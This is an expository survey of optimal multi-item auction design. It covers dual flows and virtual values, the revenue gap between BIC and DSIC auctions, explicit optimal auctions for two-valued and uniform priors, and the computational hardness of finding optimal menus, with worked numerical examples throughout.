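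Selling the pair at a price of 3 meets both conditions for equality. Every type except (1,1) buys both items, and every constraint with positive weight is tight. Type (2,2) gets a utility of 1 whether she reports truthfully or poses as a middle type. The middle types get 0 whether they report truthfully, pose as (1,1) or stay out.

The conditions rule out any other optimal auction. The signs of the virtual values determine which items each type gets. Since the constraints are tight, types (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) have utility 0 and type (2,2) has utility 1, so every buyer who gets both items pays 3.

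The same flow also explains why other auctions earn less. Pricing each item at 1 sells type (1,1) two items, each with a virtual value of −1/2, which reduces expected revenue by 1/4. If each item is priced at 2, each middle type does not get an item with a virtual value of 1/2, which also reduces expected revenue by 1/4. Lowering the price of the pair to 2.99 leaves the middle types' constraints slack by 0.01. These constraints have a total weight of 3/4, so the loss is 0.0075.

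A poorly chosen flow still gives a valid bound, but a higher one. If every type sends its flow straight to the sink, virtual values equal values and the bound is 3, the buyer's expected value for the pair. If (2,2) and the middle types instead each send 1/4 directly to (1,1), the bound is 5/2. This would be the optimal revenue if the seller could prevent (2,2) from posing as a middle type. She could then charge (2,2) the full 4 for the pair and the middle types 3.

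Cai and colleagues suggest using the optimal flow in this way to see which incentive constraints matter. Removing a constraint with positive weight is guaranteed to raise the optimal revenue only if the optimal flow is unique and the program isn't degenerate. Here the optimal flow isn't unique, because all of the 1/4 leaving (2,2) could go through (2,1) and the bound would still be 9/4. Removing only the constraint against posing as (1,2) therefore doesn't raise revenue.

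### Why some auctions need lotteries

Suppose item 2 is worth 1 or 3 instead, while item 1 is still worth 1 or 2. The optimal menu offers the pair for 4, and for 2.50 it offers item 1 together with half a chance of item 2. The flow from the previous example certifies this menu too. With the same 1/8 and 3/8 weights, the virtual values are:

| Type | Virtual value of item 1 | Virtual value of item 2 |
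|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 2 | 3 |
| (1,3) | 1/2 | 3 |
| (2,1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1,1) | −1/2 | −2 |

The bound is (5 + 3.5 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.625, exactly what the menu earns.

The virtual value of item 2 at type (2,1) is zero, so the tight constraints, rather than the virtual values, determine the probability q that this type wins the item. Type (2,3) must be indifferent between telling the truth, posing as (1,3) and posing as (2,1). Posing as (1,3) gives her a utility of 1 and posing as (2,1) gives her 2q, so q must be 1/2.

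Cai and colleagues observe that whenever the optimal auction uses a lottery, several allocations tie for the highest virtual surplus, and the auction randomizes among them in particular proportions.

### Several buyers

Earlier duality theories for additive buyers covered only a single buyer. Here, adding buyers requires little new work. In the BIC program, each buyer has her own incentive constraints, so each buyer i has her own flow. The calculation is the same as before and gives virtual values $\Phi_{ij}(v_i)$ that depend only on her own type. Since each item can go to only one buyer, expected revenue is at most

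$$\sum_v f(v)\sum_j\max\{0,\Phi_{1j}(v_1),\dots,\Phi_{nj}(v_n)\}.$$

To reach this bound, the auction must give each item to a buyer with the highest virtual value for it, if that value is positive, and every constraint with positive weight must be tight.

Take two buyers who each value two items at 1 or 2, and use the 1/8 and 3/8 flow for both. With probability 3/4, at least one buyer values a given item at 2, and the highest virtual value is 2. Otherwise, the highest virtual value is 1/2 if at least one buyer is a middle type, which has probability 3/4, and negative if neither is. The bound is therefore

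$$2\left(\tfrac34\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac{51}{16}=3.1875,$$

the same number that Border's condition gave.

The DSIC program has separate incentive constraints for each list of the other buyers' reports, so its dual has a separate flow for each buyer and each such list. A buyer's virtual values can then depend on what the other buyers report. Using the same flow for every list gives the BIC bound again, so choosing the flows separately can lower the bound but never raise it.

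In the two-buyer example, choosing the flows separately for each rival report lowers the bound. If the rival reports (1,1) or (2,2), the flow with 1/8 and 3/8 stays the same. If the rival reports (1,2), then (2,2) sends its entire 1/4 to (1,2), (1,2) sends 1/2 to (1,1), and (2,1) sends 1/4 to (1,1). Item 1 then has a virtual value of 0 for a buyer who values it at 1. If the rival reports (2,1), the flow is the same with the items swapped.

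The highest virtual values change only when both buyers are of type (1,2) or both are of type (2,1). In these cases, the virtual value of the item that both value at 1 falls from 1/2 to 0. Each case has probability 1/16, so the bound falls by 2 × 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/16, to 3.125. The auction with the previous section's DSIC payments earns exactly this amount, so it is optimal among DSIC auctions.

The dual has one weight for each incentive and IR constraint in the original program, so it is no easier to write down. For two buyers, three items and five values per item, the BIC dual has two flows and the DSIC dual has 250.

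### One item: a single chain

Suppose there is one item with values $a_1<\dots<a_K$, and all the flow at each value goes to the next lower value, with the flow at $a_1$ going to the sink. The flow from $a_{k+1}$ to $a_k$ is then the total probability of all values above $a_k$. This is the only flow into $a_k$ from another value, so substituting it into the formula for $\Phi_j(t)$ gives Myerson's virtual value for a finite prior.

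For example, suppose the item is worth 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The flow is 1/3 from value 4 to value 2, and 5/6 from value 2 to value 1. The virtual values are −4, 2/3 and 4, so the bound for one buyer is (1/2)(2/3) + (1/3)·4 = 5/3. A price of 2 earns this amount.

Cai and colleagues also show that the virtual value of $a_k$ times the probability of $a_k$ equals the change in revenue when the seller lowers her price from $a_{k+1}$ to $a_k$. In this example, lowering the price from 4 to 2 raises revenue from 4/3 to 5/3, a gain of 1/3. The value 2 has virtual value 2/3 and probability 1/2, and their product is also 1/3.

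If virtual values decrease at some point, ironing amounts to adding a cycle to the flow. Suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The chain gives virtual values of 1/3, −1 and 3 and a bound of 1.1, but no price earns more than 1. Sending an extra 4/35 from 2 to 1 and the same amount back preserves flow conservation and changes both virtual values to 1/7, their probability-weighted average. The bound falls to 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, so a price of 1 is optimal. The return flow puts weight on the constraint that stops a buyer with value 1 from reporting 2. Both constraints between these two values can be tight only if the auction treats the values alike.

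The right flow is easy to find for one item because there are few choices. Only the constraints between neighboring values are needed, so the flow can move only one step up or down, and it can reach the sink only from $a_1$. All the probability at or above $a_k$ must then pass from $a_k$ to $a_{k-1}$, which fixes the net flow between neighbors. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that the weight on every downward constraint is therefore positive in any feasible dual solution. Only the cycles can still vary, and they are chosen by ironing.

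The chain also doesn't depend on what other buyers report, so the same virtual values bound revenue under both BIC and DSIC. Myerson's auction achieves this bound in both cases.

### Several items: many possible paths

Malakhov and Vohra describe the difficulty with several items in terms of shortest paths. For a fixed allocation rule, they draw an arrow from t′ to t whose length is the most that t can pay above the payment of t′ without preferring to report t′. The length of any path from ∅ to t is then an upper bound on the payment of t, and the shortest path gives the highest payment that the constraints allow. With one item, the shortest path goes through all the lower values in order. With several items, which of the many paths is shortest depends on the allocation. The optimal flow follows the shortest paths in reverse, so finding it leads to the circular problem that Rochet describes.

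The number of paths grows quickly with the number of items. With ten items each worth 1 or 2, there are 10! paths, about 3.6 million, that go from the type that values every item at 2 to the lowest type by lowering one value at a time. A flow can split among these paths in any proportions.

With one item, the chain's weights depend only on the probabilities, but with two items they can also depend on the values. If item 2 in the lottery example is worth 1 or 5 instead of 1 or 3, sending 1/8 from (2,5) to each middle type as before gives a bound of 3.625. Sending 1/16 to (2,1) and 3/16 to (1,5) instead lowers the bound to 3.5625, which the seller can earn by offering the pair for 6, and item 1 with a one-quarter chance of item 2 for 2.25. The even split gives a weaker bound because it reduces the virtual value of item 2 at (2,1) to −1. The bound counts negative virtual values as zero, so the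 flow that pushes this value below zero doesn't lower the bound.

If swapping two items doesn't change the prior, we only need to consider symmetric flows. Averaging any flow with its mirror image gives a symmetric flow whose bound is no higher than the original's, because an average of maxima is at least the maximum of the averages.

Even so, there is no general recipe for finding an optimal flow. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou found theirs by using symmetries and then trial and error. For identical buyers and two items with different two-valued priors, the optimal flow takes one of seven forms, depending on the probabilities and the number of buyers.

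### Testing a flow by the auction it induces

Finding the right flow by trial and error requires a way to recognize it. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou construct an auction from the flow and check whether the auction is truthful. Their construction applies to BIC auctions and acyclic flows.

The auction gives each item to a buyer with the highest virtual value for it, provided that value isn't negative. It breaks ties between buyers at random, and if the highest virtual value is zero, the seller may sell the item with any fixed probability δ.

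To compute the payments, we split the flow into paths that each run from a type to the sink. For a path that starts at t, we take t's average value for what she wins. For each step from one type to the next, we then subtract the extra value that the earlier type places on what the later type wins. The payment of t is the average of these amounts over her paths, weighted by how much of her probability follows each path. In the certificate for 9/4, type (2,2) wins both items, which she values at 4. On either path, the middle type wins an item that (2,2) values at 1 more than the middle type does, and (1,1) wins nothing, so (2,2) pays 4 − 1 = 3.

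If buyers report truthfully, these payments add up to the flow's bound. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou conclude that if the induced auction is BIC and interim IR, both the auction and the flow are optimal. The flow that sends every type straight to the sink fails this test because its induced auction charges buyers their full reported value.

An auction induced by an optimal flow can also fail to be truthful if it handles zero virtual values wrongly. In the example where item 2 is worth 1 or 3, the induced auction sells item 2 to type (2,1) with probability δ. The payments are 2 + δ for (2,1), 4 for (1,3) and 4.5 − δ for (2,3). They average 2.625 for every δ, but type (2,3) would rather report (1,3) if δ is below 1/2 and (2,1) if δ is above 1/2. Only δ = 1/2 makes the auction truthful, and it gives the optimal menu.

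## Priors with an explicit optimal auction

For a few families of priors, researchers have found the optimal flow, which gives explicit formulas for the auction and its revenue. In the largest of these families, each buyer values each item at a with probability p and at b otherwise, where a < b, and all the values are independent. The symbol Δ denotes b − a. An item is high for a buyer who values it at b and low for one who values it at a. With m items, a buyer has $2^m$ possible types, but the formulas work for any number of buyers and items.

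### One buyer

For a single buyer, *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* proves that a simple menu is optimal, even among menus with lotteries. The seller prices each item at b and the grand bundle at kb + (m − k)a, for some whole number k from 0 to m. A buyer with at least k high items buys the bundle, and a buyer with fewer buys only her high items.

To find k, let R be the number of items that are high for the buyer, and suppose the seller raises k by one. Every buyer with more than k high items then pays Δ more for the bundle. A buyer with exactly k high items stops buying the bundle and takes only her high items, which costs the seller (m − k)a. Raising k therefore pays as long as

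$$\Delta\,\Pr[R>k] > (m-k)\,a\,\Pr[R=k].$$

Suppose there are ten items, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller offers each item at 2 and all ten at a bundle price. Raising the bundle price from 13 to 14 gains 848/1024 in expected revenue and loses 840/1024, so revenue rises slightly. Raising it from 14 to 15 gains 638/1024 and loses 1260/1024. The seller should therefore charge 2 for each item and 14 for all ten, which earns 12.49 on average. Pricing the items separately earns 10, and selling only the bundle earns at most 12.29, at a price of 13.

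### Two items and several buyers

Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, found the optimal revenue for two items and any number n ≥ 2 of buyers, under both DSIC and BIC. The formulas start from 2b(1 − pⁿ), which the seller earns by selling each item at b whenever it is high for somebody. They then add what she can earn from items that are low for everyone. Such items occur in three situations:

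- Both items are low for everyone, with probability $p_0=p^{2n}$.
- One item is low for everyone and the other is high for exactly one buyer, with probability $p_1=2np^{2n-1}(1-p)$.
- One item is low for everyone and the other is high for at least two buyers, with probability $p_2=2p^n\big(1-p^n-np^{n-1}(1-p)\big)$.

Write $[z]_+$ for the larger of z and 0. The optimal DSIC revenue is

$$2b(1-p^n)+p_0\Big[2a-\tfrac{1-p^2}{p^2}\Delta\Big]_+ + p_1\Big[a-\tfrac{1-p}{2p}\Delta\Big]_+ + p_2\Big[a-\tfrac{1-p}{p}\Delta\Big]_+ .$$

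The optimal BIC revenue has the same form, except that the factor multiplying $p_2$ is the same as the one multiplying $p_1$.

The brackets contain virtual values, and the seller sells the low items only if these are positive. Under DSIC, the correction depends on what the rivals report. If a rival values the other item at b, a buyer can't get that item for less than b, so the seller treats the low item as if it were sold alone. The last bracket is therefore Myerson's virtual value for a single item. If no rival values the other item at b, the seller can offer the two items together, which halves the correction. Under BIC, a buyer doesn't know which situation she is in when she reports, and the smaller correction applies in both.

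If b is at least a(1 + p)/(1 − p), all the brackets are zero, and selling each item separately at price b is optimal among both BIC and DSIC auctions. For any smaller b, the best BIC auction earns strictly more than the best DSIC auction, which earns strictly more than selling the items separately.

### How much more BIC can earn

For two buyers who value each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, the formulas give the revenues found earlier, 3.1875 under BIC and 3.125 under DSIC. The difference is exactly 2 percent. Yao traces it to two groups of profiles:

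- **Both buyers are of type (1,2), or both are of type (2,1).** The DSIC auction keeps the item that both value at 1 and collects 2 in total for the other. The BIC auction sells each buyer a half chance of both items for 1.50, so it collects 3. These profiles have total probability 1/8, which adds 1/8 to expected revenue.
- **One buyer is of type (2,2) and the other values only one item at 2.** The first buyer gets both items in either auction, but pays 3.75 in the BIC auction and 4 in the DSIC auction. These profiles have total probability 1/4, so the discount costs the seller 1/16.

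The net gain is 1/16. If we keep the low value at 1 and vary b, the gap grows until b = 2 and then shrinks to zero at b = 3. The gap also becomes negligible with many buyers, since they rarely all have the low value for an item. With values 1 and 2, it is still 1/16 for three buyers but less than 0.001 for ten.

Yao shows that the best BIC revenue also exceeds the best DSIC revenue for continuous values, when they are uniformly distributed over two separate intervals, from a to a + 1 and from 2a to 2a + 1, with a at least 20. As a grows, the gap again approaches 2 percent. An earlier result by Yao bounds such gaps by showing that the best BIC revenue is at most a constant multiple of the best DSIC revenue.

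### Any number of items under BIC

Mertzanidis and Terzoglou extended the BIC solution to any number of items. In their flow, a type with k high items splits all its flow equally among the k types obtained by changing one of those items to low. Only the type whose items are all low sends flow to the sink.

By symmetry, every link between types with k + 1 high items and types with k carries the same amount. The total flow across these links is Pr[R > k], where R is the number of high items for a random buyer. Dividing it equally gives the virtual value of a low item for a buyer with k high ones:

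$$\psi_k=a-\Delta\,\frac{\Pr[R>k]}{(m-k)\,\Pr[R=k]}.$$

The virtual value of a high item is b. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou prove that $\psi_k$ never falls as k rises, which leads to a simple allocation rule. Each item goes to a buyer for whom it is high. If there is no such buyer, the item goes to the buyer with the most high items, provided her virtual value is positive. The seller breaks ties at random.

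Under these payments, a buyer with k high items has an average utility of $\Delta(\pi_0+\dots+\pi_{k-1})$, where $\pi_z$ is the average chance that a buyer with z high items wins any given item that is low for her. Understating one value leaves her utility unchanged, and understating several cannot raise it because $\pi_z$ rises with z. If she overstates a value, she pays Δ too much whenever she wins that item. This loss is at least as large as any gain on her other items, because high items are the easiest to win.

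The optimal revenue is

$$mb(1-p^n)+m\,p^n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_{K}\big]_+ .$$

To define K, suppose one item is low for every buyer, and count how many of the other m − 1 items are high for each buyer. K is the largest of these n counts. For two buyers and three items worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, the formula gives 4.5 + 11/32, or about 4.84.

### The optimal DSIC auction

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues solved the DSIC problem for the same priors, again for any number of buyers and items. An item that some buyer reports as high is easy to sell, because that buyer will pay b for it. The only difficulty is what to do with the items that every buyer reports as low.

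Consider one buyer and fix her rivals' reports. Let D be the set of d items that no rival reports as high. The items in D that are high for her are her exclusive items, and their number, r, is her exclusive count. The other items in D are all-low. She wins her exclusive items in any case, so selling her the all-low items amounts to selling her all of D. She values D at ad + Δr, which depends on her type only through r, so the seller can apply Myerson's one-item method to r.

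If there are ℓ all-low items, each has the virtual value

$$\phi_{\ell,r}=a-\Delta\,\frac{\Pr[R>r]}{\ell\,\Pr[R=r]}$$

for a buyer with exclusive count r, where R is now the number of high items among ℓ + r items. For a fixed ℓ, this rises with r, so the all-low items should go to the buyer with the largest exclusive count. The seller sets a reserve $\theta_d$ on the count, which is the smallest r below d for which $\phi_{d-r,r}$ is positive, or d if there is no such r.

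The auction ranks the buyers by exclusive count and breaks ties by an order fixed in advance.

- **High items.** An item that somebody reports as high goes to the highest-ranked buyer who does so.
- **All-low items.** These all go to the top-ranked buyer if her exclusive count reaches the reserve. Otherwise the seller keeps them.
- **Payments.** A buyer pays her reported value for each item she receives, minus a possible discount. Let Θ be the smallest exclusive count that would reach the reserve and rank her first. The discount is Δ for each unit by which her actual count exceeds Θ.

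With one buyer, the exclusive count is her number of high items, and the auction reduces to offering each item at price b and the grand bundle at a discount. With several buyers, the exclusive count ranks them differently from the BIC auction, which counts all of a buyer's high items, even those that rivals also report as high.

### An example with two buyers

Suppose two buyers value each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 4 with probability 0.7. If D contains one item, a buyer with count 0 has a virtual value of 3 − 0.7/0.3 = 2/3 for an all-low item, so the reserve is 0. If D contains both items, this virtual value is negative at count 0 but equals 3 − 0.49/0.42 = 11/6 at count 1, so the reserve is 1. Buyer 1 wins ties.

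| High items | Probability | Outcome | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none for either buyer | 0.0081 | the seller keeps both items | 0 |
| one for one buyer, none for the other | 0.0756 | the first buyer gets the pair | 7 |
| both for one buyer, none for the other | 0.0882 | the first buyer gets the pair | 7 |
| the same single item for both buyers | 0.0882 | buyer 1 gets the pair | 7 |
| a different single item for each buyer | 0.0882 | each buyer gets her high item | 8 |
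| both for buyer 1, one for buyer 2 | 0.2058 | buyer 1 gets the pair | 7 |
| one for buyer 1, both for buyer 2 | 0.2058 | buyer 2 gets the pair | 8 |
| both for both buyers | 0.2401 | buyer 1 gets the pair | 8 |

Expected revenue is 7 × 0.4578 + 8 × 0.5341 = 7.4774. The best separate auctions earn 7.40, and the best BIC auction earns 7.5803.

In the sixth and seventh rows, the winner has an exclusive count of 1 and her rival has a count of 0, but buyer 1 pays 7 when she wins and buyer 2 pays 8. Buyer 1 gets a discount of 1 because she wins ties and would have ranked first with a count of 0, whereas buyer 2 loses ties and needed her count of 1. Every tie-breaking order gives the same expected revenue, so a seller who wants to treat the buyers alike can draw the order at random before they report.

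### Why lying does not help

With her rivals' reports fixed, a buyer can either buy the items she reports as high for b each or buy all of D for ad + ΔΘ. If a rival also reports an item as high, the buyer can get it only by paying b.

Her report on the items in D doesn't change these prices. It only determines which option she gets, and reporting truthfully gets her the better one. Buying D leaves her with positive utility if her true count exceeds Θ, but D costs more than it is worth to her if the count is lower.

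The buyer can change Θ only through the items that rivals report as high. If she also reports such an item as high, it may no longer be exclusive to a rival. The rival's count then falls by one, which can lower Θ by one and save her Δ. But if the item is really low for her, she loses Δ by paying b for something worth a. Reporting a high item as low can't lower Θ, so that doesn't help either.

In the example, suppose buyer 1 has type (3,4) and her rival reports (4,3). If buyer 1 reports truthfully, she gets item 2 for 4 and has zero utility. If she reports (4,4), her rival's count falls to 0 and she gets both items for 7, which is what they are worth to her, so she gains nothing by misreporting.

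### The DSIC revenue formula

The optimal DSIC revenue is

$$mb(1-p^n)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,[\phi_{\ell,e^*}]_+\big],$$

where e* is the largest exclusive count at a profile and the second term is zero when there are no all-low items. To prove that no auction earns more, Liu and colleagues construct a separate flow for each buyer and each list of rivals' reports.

In the example, the first term is 2 × 4 × 0.91 = 7.28. The second is

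$$0.0756\times\tfrac{11}{6}+0.0882\times\tfrac23=0.1386+0.0588=0.1974,$$

for the same total of 7.4774. The two probabilities are those of the second and fourth rows of the table, the only cases in which the seller sells an all-low item. For two buyers and three items worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, the formula gives 4.5 + 17/64, or about 4.77, compared with 4.84 under BIC.

An algorithm can compute both the outcome at any profile and the expected revenue in polynomial time. The auction is deterministic and optimal even among randomized auctions, so lotteries never raise DSIC revenue for these priors. This depends on the items having the same prior, since the seller needed a lottery when one item was worth 1 or 2 and the other 1 or 3. The restriction to two values matters too, since exact optimization becomes #P-hard when the number of values is part of the input.

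### Unequal buyers and unequal items

Mertzanidis and Terzoglou also solve two less symmetric cases with two items, both under BIC. In the first, the buyers have different chances of high values, so buyer i values each item at a with probability $q_i$. Each buyer's virtual values come from the same flow as before, with $q_i$ in place of p.

The resulting auction favors buyers who are less likely to have high values. Suppose a = 1 and b = 2, with $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_2$ = 0.6. If buyer 1 values both items at 1, each item has a virtual value of 0.88 for her. If buyer 2 values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 2, item 1 has a virtual value of 0.67 for her. Item 1 therefore goes to buyer 1, even though buyer 2 has high values for more items.

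In the second case, the buyers have the same prior, but the chance of a low value differs between the items, p for item 1 and q for item 2. The seven forms of the optimal flow differ in how type (b,b) divides her flow between the two middle types. If a/b is less than (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − pq), the seller should sell each item at price b. In four of the other forms, the flow makes one virtual value zero, so the seller can adjust how often she sells that item.

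For example, let two buyers value the items at 1 or 2, with p = 0.45 and q = 0.4. If the seller always sold item 1 when its highest virtual value was zero, type (1,2) would win item 1 with probability 0.315, while type (2,1) wins item 2 with probability 0.29. A buyer of type (2,2) would then gain more by reporting (1,2) than by reporting (2,1), but she must be indifferent between these reports because the flow puts weight on both. The seller therefore sells item 1 only 92 percent of the time when its highest virtual value is zero, which lowers type (1,2)'s probability of winning it to 0.29.

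### When the grand bundle is enough

For one buyer, Mertzanidis and Terzoglou allow the items to have any independent finite priors, which may differ from one another and have more than two values. They prove that if we add the same amount c to every possible value, selling only the grand bundle is optimal once c is large enough, and they give explicit bounds on how large c must be. For continuous priors on the interval from c to c + 1, the revenue from selling only the grand bundle gets arbitrarily close to the optimal revenue as c grows.

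The one-buyer formula for two values shows how this happens. Suppose ten items are each worth a or a + 1 with equal probability. Once a exceeds 1013/90, or about 11.3, the best k is at most 1. A buyer with any high item then takes the bundle, and the separate item prices no longer matter. The seller charges 10a + 1 for the bundle until a reaches 102.3. Above that, she charges 10a so that every buyer accepts, because the small chance of losing the sale when all ten items are low outweighs the extra revenue from the higher price.

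### Two buyers and uniformly distributed values

With two buyers, always selling the items together loses some of the competition between them, because each buyer may value a different item more. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, found the auction that best balances bundling against competition for each item when all four values are independent and uniformly distributed between c and c + 1. This is the first explicit solution for several additive buyers and several items with independent values from a single continuous distribution.

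The auction gives each possible outcome a score and chooses the one with the highest:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| one buyer gets both items | her total value for them |
| each buyer gets one item | the sum of their values for the items they get, minus 1/3 |
| no sale | 2c + ε |

where

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt{4c^2+6}-2c}{3}.$$

A buyer who wins both items pays the larger of her rival's total value and the reserve, 2c + ε. If the rival's total is above the reserve, a buyer who wins one item pays the rival's value for it plus 1/3. A buyer therefore gets a discount for taking both items. The reserve equals the price the seller would set for the pair if there were only one buyer.

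For example, let c = 10, and suppose buyer 1 values the two items at 10.9 and 10.2, while buyer 2 values them at 10.3 and 10.7. Buyer 1 values the first item 0.6 more than buyer 2 does, and buyer 2 values the second item 0.5 more than buyer 1 does. Both differences exceed 1/3, so the seller splits the items. Buyer 1 pays 10.63 for the first item, and buyer 2 pays 10.53 for the second. If buyer 2 valued the second item at only 10.5, her advantage would be 0.3, and buyer 1 would get both items for 20.8.

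Okada and Mikami prove that this auction is optimal among all DSIC and ex post IR auctions, including those with lotteries, if c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07. On average, it earns

$$2c+\frac{637}{810}+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon^3}{12}+\frac{3\varepsilon^5}{40}\Big),$$

where the part in parentheses comes from the reserve.

They also verified their main theorem, including the revenue formula, in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

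With c = 10, the optimal revenue is about 20.786. Separate second-price auctions earn 20.667, and a second-price auction of the pair earns 20.767. The optimal auction's reserve is 20.05 and adds about 0.00001 to revenue, because the two buyers' totals are rarely both below it. If the seller must always sell both items, the same auction without a reserve is optimal for every c ≥ 0 and earns 2c + 637/810.

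The bound of 91/15 comes from the proof and may not be the lowest possible. For c between 5/4 and 91/15, the formula still gives the auction's revenue, but nobody has shown that the auction is optimal. Below 5/4, ε exceeds 1/3, so the reserve also affects when the seller splits the items, and the solution may look different. For values between 0 and 1, the best auction that Okada and Mikami report, found with a neural network called GemNet, earns about 0.876, while the best known upper bound is 0.892.

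## Why one buyer with many items is already hard

The explicit formulas above apply only to special priors. There is probably no efficient algorithm that finds an optimal auction for every prior, even with a single additive buyer whose values for the items are independent. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for items with two possible values each, if a standard assumption about counting problems holds. Later papers proved similar results for priors with very simple optimal menus, and for items that all have the same prior.

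### A short prior and a huge program

This linear program is hard to solve when the items are independent because it is exponentially longer than the description of the prior. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but that means polynomial in the length of the program, not of the prior's description.

The size of the linear program doesn't prove that the problem is hard. When all the items have the same two-valued prior, the program is just as large, but the best menu is easy to compute. A hardness proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those that don't construct the program. Such proofs usually reduce a counting problem to the auction problem by building a prior for which the count can be computed from the optimal auction.

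### What counts as a solution

Computing the optimal revenue and running an optimal auction are separate problems. If a seller posts a price of 50 for the grand bundle, running the auction takes one comparison, between the buyer's total value and 50. The expected revenue depends on the probability that this total is at least 50, and Liu and colleagues point out that computing such revenues exactly is #P-hard. Conversely, a seller who knows the optimal revenue may still not know which auction earns it.

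Daskalakis and colleagues require two algorithms to run the auction. The first turns the prior into a description of an auction, in any format. The second uses this description and a buyer's type to produce the outcome, drawing it at random if the auction uses lotteries. Both must run in polynomial time on average. They require the second algorithm because otherwise the phrase "the optimal auction for this prior" would count as a solution.

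The second algorithm's running time includes the buyer's calculations, since a seller could otherwise leave the hard computation to her. For example, suppose the seller knows a buyer's value for every item but not her budget, which caps what any set is worth to her. The seller can easily offer every set at the sum of its items' values and let the buyer choose. But a buyer with a budget of B then has to find the most valuable set that costs at most B, which is NP-hard.

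### The theorem

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that there is no expected polynomial-time solution unless ZPP ⊇ P^#P. ZPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that some randomized algorithm solves without error in polynomial time on average. P^#P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to #P counting problems. P^#P contains NP, so if ZPP contained P^#P, every NP problem would have a fast randomized algorithm, which few researchers expect. The condition involves ZPP instead of P only because the auction may be random.

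The theorem holds for a single additive buyer with independent items, where each item's value is one of two rational numbers, drawn with rational probabilities. With one buyer, DSIC and BIC are the same, so the theorem covers both.

### From the full program to a flow

Suppose the buyer values item j at $a_j+\Delta_j$ (high) with probability $h_j$ and at $a_j$ (low) otherwise. Her type is then the set S of items with high values, which occurs with probability f(S). Let u(S) be the utility of type S and $x_j(S)$ its probability of winning item j.

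Daskalakis and colleagues relax the full program by keeping only the incentive constraints between types that differ in one item. For ten items, this leaves 10,240 constraints out of about a million. They also drop the requirement that winning probabilities be nonnegative.

In the relaxed program, every type wins her high items for certain. If the seller sells a type more of a high item at full value, her menu entry only becomes less attractive to the type who values that item less. For a low item j, the seller has to stop type S ∪ {j} from posing as S, which would earn her $u(S)+\Delta_j x_j(S)$. The seller raises $x_j(S)$ until this constraint binds:

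$$x_j(S)=\frac{u(S\cup\{j\})-u(S)}{\Delta_j}\qquad (j\notin S).$$

The utilities now determine the whole auction. Expected revenue is the expected value of the high items, which is a constant, plus

$$\sum_S f(S)\,G(S)\,u(S),\qquad G(S)=\sum_{j\in S}\frac{a_j}{h_j\Delta_j}-1-\sum_j\frac{a_j}{\Delta_j}.$$

If the seller leaves type S more utility, she collects less from S and sells S fewer low items, but she can sell more to the types that S might imitate. G(S) is the net effect. The remaining constraints are u(S) ≥ 0 and $u(S\cup\{j\})-u(S)\le\Delta_j$.

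The dual of the relaxed program is a minimum-cost flow problem on a lattice, with the type whose items are all high at the top. A type with positive G supplies f(S)G(S) units of flow, and a type with negative G can absorb up to f(S)|G(S)| units. Each step down the lattice changes one item j from high to low, at a cost of $\Delta_j$ per unit of flow. The goal is to absorb all the supply at minimum total cost. Flow had to balance at every type in the earlier dual, but it doesn't here because some types can absorb it.

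### Filling the types in order of cost

Daskalakis and colleagues use priors for which only the top type supplies flow. Every path from the top type to a type S has the same cost, the sum of $\Delta_j$ over the items that are low in S. The minimum-cost flow, which they call the canonical solution, therefore fills the types in increasing order of cost until the supply runs out.

The earlier lottery example, with one item worth 1 or 2 and the other worth 1 or 3, shows how this works:

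| Type | G | Supply or capacity | Cost from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 0.5 | supplies 0.125 | 0 |
| (1,3) | −1.5 | absorbs up to 0.375 | 1 |
| (2,1) | −0.5 | absorbs up to 0.125 | 2 |
| (1,1) | −2.5 | absorbs up to 0.625 | 3 |

All the flow goes to (1,3), at a total cost of 0.125. Adding the expected value of the high items, 2.5, gives the optimal revenue of 2.625.

By duality, utility falls by the full $\Delta_j$ at each step that carries flow, and any type with spare capacity has zero utility. If the supply runs out at a type S\* and leaves her partly full, then

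$$u(S)=\max\{0,\ \text{cost}(S^*)-\text{cost}(S)\}.$$

In the example, S\* is (1,3), so type (2,3) has utility 1 and the other types have utility 0. Type (2,1) therefore wins item 2 with probability (1 − 0)/2 = 1/2, as in the optimal menu.

Buyers would get the same utilities if the seller offered only the grand bundle, at a price equal to its value for S\*, which is 4 in the example. The optimal auction earns more than offering only the bundle at this price because it also sells high items and lotteries to types who value the bundle below that price.

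Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the relaxed solution also satisfies the constraints that the relaxation removed if u is monotone and supermodular. Monotone means that u never falls when another item becomes high, and supermodular means that the increase is at least as large when more of the other items are high. The formula for u has both properties. Monotonicity keeps the winning probabilities nonnegative, and supermodularity ensures that types with more high items win each item at least as often. As with a single item, the constraints between neighboring types then imply all the others. When S\* is only partly full, the optimal direct mechanism is also unique.

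### A count hidden in the order

To run the optimal auction, one has to know which types come before S\*. Their order depends on sums of the $\Delta_j$, and finding a set's position in such an order is a counting problem.

Daskalakis and colleagues use a ranking problem. For a list of positive integers, it asks whether a given set is among the first k sets of its size when they are ordered by sum. To see why this is #P-hard, suppose we want to count the subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4} with a sum of at most 5. If we add 5.5 to the list, it ranks fifth among the single numbers, so four of the original numbers are at most 5. If we also add a tiny number, the pair of 5.5 and the tiny number ranks ninth among the pairs. Four of the eight pairs before it combine an original number with the tiny one, so the other four are pairs of original numbers with a sum of at most 5. Continuing with larger sets gives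 the full count.

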